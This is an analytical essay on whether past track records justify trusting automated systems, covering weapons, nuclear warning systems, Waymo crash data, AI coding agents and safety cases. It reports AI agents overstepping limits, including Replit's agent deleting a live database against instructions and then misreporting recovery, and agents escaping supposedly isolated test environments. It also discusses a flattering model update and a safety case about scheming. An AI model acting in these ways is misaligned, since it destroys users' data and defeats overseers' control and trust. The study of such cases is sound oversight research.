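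The official investigation emphasised stress and human error, but Ding thinks the design deserves more of the blame. The display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. In the 1970s, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change display. The computer may also have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft coming in to land. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

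Even if Aegis's data had always been accurate, that record would therefore not have shown that its crews could use the data under attack. The accident also does not show that the navy should have let Aegis decide alone, because a climbing aircraft isn't necessarily an airliner and an automatic system might have fired too.

According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the US Army's procedures for Patriot favoured the system's judgement, while the US Navy's for Aegis favoured the human's. The paper concludes that an organisation can reduce automation bias but that accidents remain possible, especially when people are under stress. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* blames many problems,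 some of them systemic.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

No country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so no warning system has detected a real attack, and every alarm so far has been false.

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live system, and Ding writes that a circuit at a ground station failed briefly at the same time. The United States began preparing to retaliate. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

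On 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused two more alarms. The warning centre continually sent messages reporting zero missiles to show that the line was working, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the sensors again showed no missiles, and officers grew suspicious because the numbers kept changing for no apparent reason and differed between command posts.

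On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile and then four more, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the satellite system because it was new and had gone into service too early. If it had worked perfectly for twenty years, he might have believed it. He could not launch missiles himself, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack.

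Whether an automatic system would have started a war in each case depends on where it got its information. In 1979 and 1980 the errors arose downstream of the sensors, so a program connected directly to the satellites and radars would have detected no missiles. In 1983 the sensors themselves were wrong, and a program that acted on the satellite data alone would have retaliated, unlike one that required ground radar to confirm the launch.

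Any such program would also need a very low rate of false alarms. A US Senate report of 1980 counted about 150 in eighteen months, or about 100 a year, that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack had begun. Even if a real attack came once a century on average, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. Officers dismissed nearly all the false alarms quickly by considering things the alarm did not measure, such as whether the two countries were in a crisis.

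The human record is also thin. People handled all four of the famous alarms correctly, but four successes can't rule out a failure rate of one in two. A machine can be doubted because it has never faced a real attack, but officers are open to a similar doubt because they have rarely faced a convincing false alarm.

### The argument for automated retaliation

A country with nuclear weapons deters attack by making sure it can strike back. Its threat to retaliate becomes less believable if an enemy's first missiles could kill its leaders or cut their communications. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster and stealthier missiles might soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide what to do and give the order. They proposed an automated system that could respond in time.

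The Soviet Union had already built something similar, called Perimeter. Former Soviet officers have said that leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the military command, a small crew in a bunker could order a launch. Accounts differ on how much of this was automatic. A system like Perimeter may reduce the danger of war by mistake, because leaders who know that retaliation is assured can wait to see whether a warning is real. It also responds to explosions, which are much harder to confuse with sunlight on a cloud than missile launches are.

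The largest nuclear powers have little need to retaliate within minutes, because their submarines at sea already allow them to do so days after an attack. A country would switch on an automatic retaliation system only in a crisis, when its forces are behaving unusually and an accidental explosion or a failed communications link is most likely. Nobody could test the system under real conditions. Years without an accidental launch would come almost entirely from peacetime, and would be very weak evidence of how the system would behave in a crisis.

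Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect the greatest interest in automating nuclear forces from countries that fear losing their ability to strike back. Some governments might also want automation so that a few trusted people can control the weapons if the army turns against the government. They note that simple rule-based programs tend to do badly in situations their designers did not foresee, and that an enemy can fool modern neural networks with false data. They still see benefits in some automation, which, if used carefully, could process information and pass on orders more reliably, giving leaders more time to think.

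### What 90% accuracy means for 1,000 names

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. His sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said the program had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its names by hand and found it was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved its wide use. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was a man.

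The Israeli military denied this, saying that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist, that the system was a database for comparing sources of intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the software or the sample, so the 90% figure depends on what the officers told Abraham.

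If they were right, one in ten people on the list, or about 3,700 of 37,000, would not have been militants even by the army's own definition. This figure doesn't include relatives and neighbours who were nearby when a bomb fell.

A sample of that size would measure the error rate fairly well. If checkers confirmed 270 names out of 300, the true accuracy was probably between 87% and 93%, or 70 to 130 mistakes per 1,000 names. But this holds only for names chosen in the same way. Abraham's sources said that the program gave each person a score, and that the army sometimes lowered the score needed for a strike when it wanted more targets. The added names would presumably be more doubtful, so the sample's error rate would not apply to them. The officers also said that the army did not routinely check afterwards whom it had killed in strikes on junior militants, in which case mistakes in use would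 have gone uncounted.

The meaning of the 90% figure also depends on which people it covers. Abraham describes a check of names that the program had already picked out. Suppose instead that a developer claims 90% accuracy for everyone the program assesses, and that 2,000 out of 100,000 adults are militants. The program correctly marks 1,800 militants and wrongly marks 9,800 of the other 98,000 adults. About 845 of every 1,000 names on its list would then be wrong, although the developer's claim would be true.

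Nobody has published how often analysts err without the software. If they were wrong 15% of the time, a program with a 10% error rate would be more accurate. It would also be far faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that an earlier AI system had produced 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year that the army had previously found in Gaza. An analyst who names 50 people with a 15% error rate makes seven or eight mistakes, while a program that names 1,000 with a 10% error rate makes 100. An army can therefore kill more people by mistake with more accurate software if it uses the software to strike more often.

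### Disputes of 2025 and 2026, and the case for speed

Outsiders still have little evidence about how armies use AI to choose targets. In May 2025 Microsoft, which sells cloud computing to the Israeli defence ministry, said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own computers, so its reviews might well have missed such use. That September, after journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft cut off some services to the unit.

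In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying they were not reliable enough. Officials wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. A good record at writing software or summarising documents would not have shown that the models were reliable enough for such weapons, because they had no comparable record of choosing whom to attack.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, argues that the Pentagon should have AI weapons certified before it awards a contract. ARI says that once a system is in service, it is largely too late to decide whether people can supervise it properly. This agrees with Ding's account of Patriot and Aegis. Certification could have caught a missing altitude display or a drifting clock, but it would help less against an enemy who studies the certified system for flaws the testers missed.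 In a March 2026 opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, wrote that it is a design failure to have a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions. He also wrote that leaks suggested AI might already be influencing where bombs land, but gave no source.

The military case for automation is strongest when a delay would get people killed. Hawley, despite his criticism, thinks automatic firing is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together. If a crew needs a minute for each decision and ten missiles arrive within four minutes, six will get through however good the crew's judgement is. Commanders can limit the risk by keeping friendly aircraft out of the area and switching to automatic mode only during such an attack.

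Planned strikes on named people are rarely so urgent. Some targets move, and an army may lose its chance if it waits. But at 20 seconds each, one officer can check 1,000 names in less than six hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, which is about a week's work for ten people.

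## Systems in service: driverless cars and AI agents

Operators of driverless taxis know how far their cars have driven. When an operator publishes its mileage, anyone can divide the number of crashes by the miles driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. Failure rates are harder to calculate from accident investigations, because investigators rarely count how often the same equipment worked, and for weapons, because armed forces seldom publish how often they have used them.

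Driverless taxis are probably the best case for trusting a track record. They do the same job in the same cities every day with nobody at the wheel, so their record comes from the same work they would be trusted to continue. Serious crashes are also hard to overlook, and US rules require operators to report them.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs nearly 4,000 driverless taxis in more than ten American cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas that Waymo includes in its safety statistics. The company publishes these crash rates per million miles:

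| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The rates cover every crash, whoever caused it. To work out the human figures, Waymo's researchers did the following:

1. They took police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis run, and kept only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, leaving out freeways.
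2. They counted vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts twice, because each of them had a crash.
3. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile.
4. For injury crashes, they raised the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. They made no such correction for the other two outcomes.

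Without the correction in the last step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true average for that distance is nine, it would still have about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

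About half of driverless crashes involve an empty car, which lowers the injury figures somewhat because nobody is inside to be hurt. Empty cars can't explain most of the drop in injuries, because airbag deployments fell by just as much and don't depend on whether the car is carrying anyone.

A more common objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Critics quoted by Infobae argue that comparing that average with new cars full of expensive sensors mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested the part about old cars using insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation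 of cars, so the age of the cars explains very little. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend would need that figure, but a city deciding whether to allow the taxis should compare them with the drivers it has.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% rarer, almost exactly Waymo's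 own figure.

Teoh and colleagues also found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. This result counts against the occasional suspicion that driverless cars avoid blame by braking abruptly and letting others hit them.

The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because, as Collision Repair Mag notes, it comes from about 555,000 miles, in which an average human driver in the study would have had about two crashes.

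### Deaths, snow and freeways

Waymo has not driven far enough to test whether its cars reduce deaths, as the company acknowledges. Americans have roughly one road death per 100 million miles, which would mean about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. At least two people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and fell into the path of another car, according to a federal report described in the Arizona news story *Data*. An average driver would have about a 43% chance of being in crashes that killed two or fewer people over the same distance, so the count is hardly evidence either way.

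Cars that cause far fewer serious injuries will probably also cause fewer deaths, since the two usually have similar causes. But this is an inference from injuries to deaths, and it could be wrong if the software had a rare fault that was nearly always fatal.

The record also covers a limited range of conditions. None of the cities has much snow, so it is weak evidence about driving on a January night in Boston. It also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how the cars handle construction sites. No Waymo in Phoenix had been in a reported incident related to freeway construction, so the pause was not a reaction to crashes there, and a company relying only on its crash statistics would have kept the service running.

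### The school buses of Austin

When an American school bus stops for children and flashes its red lights, other drivers must stop too. In October 2025 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. Bus cameras in Austin, Texas, had been recording the same violation. In a letter now in NHTSA's files, the school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

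None of these cars hit anyone, so the violations did not affect the crash rates. A fleet could pass every stopped school bus it met and still have excellent crash statistics until it hit a child. The right measure of exposure was the number of times Waymo's cars had met a stopped school bus, not the hundreds of millions of miles they had driven. Judging their safety also required knowing how often they had waited.

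Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the cars on roughly those grounds. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he says the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, there had been no collisions, and human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. He was confident that Waymo's cars performed better around school buses than human drivers did.

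A rough calculation makes that doubtful for the period before the company's software fix. At 1.5 a week, Waymo would commit about 54 violations in a 36-week school year. To match human drivers, its cars would have to make up at least one in 200 of the vehicles on the road. Americans drive nearly 10,000 miles a year per person, so a city of a million people would drive nearly 10 billion miles. Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin up to June 2026, which would be about one in 450 of the city's miles even if they had driven them all in a single year. School buses run at particular times and places, so the estimate could be well off, but it suggests that Waymo's cars committed more violations per mile than human drivers did.

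People also trusted the fix's record too early. On 5 November 2025 Waymo wrote to the district that it had updated the software, but five of the 19 violations came after that letter. Waymo completed a further update on 17 November, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than humans in this situation. The violations continued, and in late January the district's count was 23, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

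In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was supposedly complete. The fix was therefore not enough, but it did not necessarily make things worse, because the fleet was growing and the later period may have been longer. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the regulator has not published the total, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

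### Help from a distance

One violation was caused by a remote assistant's mistake, which the count of violations does not show. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says that an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

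Waymo's cars drive themselves but can request information from remote assistants when a situation is unclear. The company's record therefore reflects the performance of both the cars and the assistants. The assistants presumably improve it usually, but in one case an assistant undid the car's correct initial action.

Remote help can also run short. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, mention that Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other cars when a large power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025. Waymo later explained that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some sat in the road waiting for an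 answer.

Suppose 500 cars each send a request for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. One busy person can handle the resulting 50 requests an hour. If a power cut makes every car send a request every ten minutes, the total rises to 3,000 an hour, which would occupy 50 people. Years of ordinary operation would not reveal this problem, because the requests would arrive one at a time. The seven terminals at the British air traffic centre had much the same weakness. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to increase its fleet to 20,000 cars, so the number of people answering requests matters as much as the miles the cars have driven.

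A record can also make a system look worse than it is. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a girl who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes investigators' preliminary findings that she came out between two queuing vehicles and reported minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that, by its own model, an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. This counts as one more injury crash in the statistics, even if the model is right and the car drove well. But the model assumes that the human starts at the same speed, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA said it would examine that too.

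### Cars that still need a driver

Waymo's record comes from cars without drivers. Other companies have built large records with a person in the driver's seat, and those are much harder to interpret.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and each time it discarded her earlier movements and predicted her path without them. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software detected an emergency, it waited another second before acting, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard.

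The person in the driver's seat was supposed to compensate for all this, but she was looking down at a phone. She had driven the same route dozens of times. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn, when it cut the number to one. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with its own system on, and the car avoided the collision in 17.

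The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about automation complacency. Most of the safeguards were no longer in place by the time of the crash, although the software still needed them. The published findings show how little protection one person provides on the seventieth lap of a familiar route, but they do not show that Uber removed the second person because of a good safety record.

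Tesla's Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver must still watch the road. Kahn and colleagues report that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried it in 2016 and wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits, absorbed in messages and calls. Within weeks, a driver using Autopilot died when his car failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

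NHTSA went on to examine nearly a thousand crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into the update.

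Tesla publishes the number of miles its cars drive per crash with Autopilot on, and the figure is much higher than the national average. But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The figure also leaves out crashes that drivers prevented by taking over in time. A company that wanted to remove the driver would need a log of those takeovers, like the hospital's log of its pharmacist's corrections.

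### Reports that operators write themselves

US operators must report crashes but not mileage, and of the driverless companies in the IIHS study, only Waymo volunteered its driverless miles. The same researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without those companies' mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether these numbers are high.

To work around the missing mileage data, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Across all operators, single-vehicle crashes and crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This comparison helps show how driverless cars crash, but not how often, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often in every category would have the same shares.

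The study, a preprint by a single researcher, is more revealing about the reports. Operators write the descriptions of their own crashes. In at least 18% of crashes in which an airbag went off, the operator recorded this in a separate field but left it out of the description. Jang also used an AI model to identify, from the descriptions, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Operators need not have lied, since a description that begins with the other driver's mistake may be enough to mislead a reader.

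Waymo deserves more trust than most companies that assess their own safety, because outsiders can download its crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation. Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on Waymo's descriptions of its crashes. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, still warns that a dashboard of totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. The school bus incidents lend his warning some support, although nobody has shown that the totals are wrong.

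### What users let AI agents do

Anthropic's study of Claude Code, published in February 2026, found that experienced users approve fewer steps and interrupt more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions. This rose to more than 40% by about 750 sessions.

Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. Users may have shifted from approving actions to vetoing them, but other explanations also fit these figures. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, so has less need to interrupt. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to stay, and they may give it longer jobs that leave more time for an interruption.

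The bigger problem is that the interruption figures leave out the mistakes nobody noticed, which are the ones that matter when deciding whether to trust the agent. Anthropic also reported that its own staff stepped in less often over the last months of 2025, down from 5.4 times a session to 3.3. This could mean that the agent had improved or that the staff had stopped checking its work. The agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period. Together, these results are decent evidence of progress, though the company made both measurements itself.

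Most of what agents do is not very dangerous. Anthropic estimated that about 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight that nobody can undo. Its record on the other 992 is mostly irrelevant to how it handles those eight.

The other way to supervise an agent is to review its work afterwards, which gets harder as agents produce more. In a study released in late 2025, Hao He and colleagues compared software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced much more code at first, but that gain faded, while the code stayed more complex and set off more warnings from automatic checkers. Complex code takes longer to read, so a team might have more to review and less chance of understanding it. Roda worries in *When nobody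 checks the work* that AI tools may now change software faster than people can check the changes.

An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for checking its work. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites a 2021 study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. He points out that a person can approve an agent's output without understanding any of it, so a log full of approvals is not evidence that anyone checked. A one-word approval can also follow careful thought, but the log looks the same in both cases.

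### Agents with broad permissions

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told it repeatedly not to change anything without permission. On about the ninth day it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand company executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating its agents' development databases from the live ones.

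Lemkin's instruction worked only as long as the agent followed it, so it was not a safeguard. The agent could have deleted the database at any time, and eight days without a deletion were weak evidence that it wouldn't.

Amazon's case is more disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that an outage of about 13 hours the previous December had begun when engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer's access permissions had been broader than they should have been, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with none. It also said the outage had affected one service, a cost-tracking tool, in one of its two regions in mainland China. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory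 review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems.

In March the same newspaper reported that Amazon had called its engineers to a meeting about a run of failures on its shopping site, and that an internal note had mentioned changes made with AI assistance. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

As Amazon says, a person with the same permissions could probably have caused the December outage, but this defence is weaker than it sounds because people usually hesitate before deleting a whole environment. A company that gives an agent an engineer's permissions is relying on it to stop at the same points. Outsiders can't settle what happened, because Amazon has the logs and an interest in selling Kiro. But in both accounts, the permissions were too broad.

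AI companies have made a similar mistake in their own laboratories. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents being tested had reached outside organisations' systems from test environments the companies had believed were isolated. A record of earlier tests that ended without incident doesn't show whether the agents behaved well, the barrier held or no agent tried to get past it.

All these cases became public because somebody complained, leaked or confessed. Like accident reports, they don't give a failure rate, because nobody publishes how often an agent could have deleted a live database or how often one did. AI agents have no equivalent of the federal list of driverless car crashes, and there is no agreed definition of what would count as a crash for an agent.

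### New versions and old records

Driverless cars and AI agents also share the problem that the system with the good record may no longer be the one in use. Waymo combines all its software versions in its statistics. It argues that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, that splitting the data into smaller groups would give less certain results, and that it tests every new version separately before release. These are fair points, and successive versions have a lot in common. Still, the total is evidence about an average of many versions, most of which are no longer in use.

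The fleet now covers about 50 million miles every three months, so a version that stays on the road for six weeks will drive roughly 24 million. Human drivers would have about five serious-injury crashes in that distance, so a version that had none would very probably be safer than they are. It is far harder to show that a new version is as safe as earlier ones, which had only about one such crash per 90 million miles. A version three times as dangerous would still have about a 45% chance of driving for six weeks without a serious-injury crash.

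Minor crashes are a better early warning. The same version would normally have about 16 injury crashes of any kind in six weeks, and a jump to 48 would be obvious well before the six weeks were over. But this works only if the new fault also causes minor crashes, and a fault that makes cars pass school buses doesn't.

Developers of language models change them more drastically, often every few months, and training that improves a model at one task can change its behaviour at others. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days, because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, and OpenAI had released the update even though some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The name and interface stayed the same, so most users had no reason to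 think their experience of the model was out of date.

A system that nobody has touched can still fail when something around it changes. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's online office services went down for about a day. Roda reports the company's early explanation that a network upgrade had introduced a fault, which had no effect until a later change exposed it. Until then, the smooth running of the services had seemed to confirm that the upgrade was safe. The American ground stop the next day also began with routine maintenance, when a contractor was replacing a router. Roda adds that the aviation agency's backup communications ran on the same network as the main ones.

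Users seem to carry their trust over from one version to the next. Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was fairly smooth, even though the company released new models during that time. If better models were the only cause, we would expect a jump at each release. Anthropic took the smoothness as a sign of other possible causes, including users growing more comfortable with the tool. Each new model started with about as much freedom as users had come to allow the last one, before it had any record of its own.

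## Ways to hand over control more safely, and whether they work

A developer could instead give each new version very little to do at first and extend its role as its own record grows, but it is hard to know how fast to do this.

### Expanding in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose a method for deciding how quickly to extend a system's use, which they call *confidence bootstrapping*. An assessor starts with some confidence, from design and testing, that the system has no dangerous faults. This justifies a little use, and if no accident occurs, the record justifies more. They calculate how much more with conservative Bayesian inference, making worst-case assumptions wherever the assessor can't justify better ones. The calculation gives a multiple, k. After T hours without an accident, the system can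 run for another kT hours before the chance of an accident exceeds the assessor's chosen limit.

In their driverless-car example, simulations and track tests have made the assessor 80% confident that the cars would cause at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. Over the million kilometres or less of a short trial, that is almost as good as having no faults. If the assessor will accept a 10% chance of an accident in each further stage, k is 3. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month:

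| Month | Cars on the road | Accident-free car-months by the end | Further car-months this supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

After the third month, the nine cars can run for another 4.3 months. The 10% limit doesn't apply to the first month, because there is no record yet and the assessor has only the initial 80%.

Suppose the assessor was wrong, and the cars cause an accident every 50 car-months. The trial would have only a 23% chance of an accident in the first three months, so it would probably not reveal the problem by then. But a company that launched 1,000 of these cars at once would have about 20 accidents in the first month. Even if starting small doesn't reveal a dangerous system early, it limits how many people the system can hurt before someone discovers the danger, provided that someone notices the first accident and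 stops the expansion.

A growing fleet also uses up its permitted exposure quickly. In another example, five vehicles run for two years in a controlled setting such as a mine, and k is 5. Their 120 vehicle-months permit another 600, enough to keep five vehicles running for ten years. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 will last only about ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the time remaining never falls below about 15 months.

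The method can't make up for weak evidence at the start. To be 95% sure that a system will safely get through as much use as it has already had, an assessor must start at least 82% confident that it has no dangerous faults. For a hundred times as much use, the assessor must start about 95% confident, so the track record adds almost nothing.

A single accident destroys the assessor's confidence. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an accident would be a very bad sign, but a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have some accidents. The method also assumes neither the vehicles nor their surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers cars that have driven through autumn and winter and are about to face spring and summer. The assessor must state how confident they are that the new season is at least as safe as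 the old one, and more winter driving alone can't settle that.

The 2022 talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* objects that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, and that releasing software updates in phases has the same problem. It proposes basing each expansion on the safety argument instead of the mileage. The objection is serious if the initial 80% is a guess. But if the 80% comes from a good argument, a company can use both the argument and the driving record, and stop expanding when either gets worse.

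### Safety cases and the search for what would defeat them

Engineers use the term *safety case* for an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), industries from car-making to healthcare have adopted safety cases, and people now write them for AI systems. To make a safety case, an organisation has to write down the assumptions behind a handover, including any about the track record, so that other people can challenge them. A *defeater* is a reason why a step in the argument might fail.

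The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, but it was useless. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Nimrod over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, describes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* how the manufacturers took four years to write the safety case. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base took no part, and few knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

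The aircraft's record was part of the reason. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They were supposed to be looking for dangers, but because of the record they believed there was little to find. That record included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had not alarmed anyone.

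Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to conclude that it is. He also wanted them to be short and written with help from the people who operate and maintain the equipment. Many of his complaints had come up years earlier in an inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, so recommending good safety cases is evidently not enough to get them.

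Outsiders can find weaknesses with fairly little work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case published by the AI company Google DeepMind. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind said that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an understanding of its own situation to do that, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one.

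The reviewers attacked the first step, which DeepMind had supported partly by claiming that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. But in 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. These accidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks even when nobody is trying to hide it, though they don't show that a scheming model would succeed.

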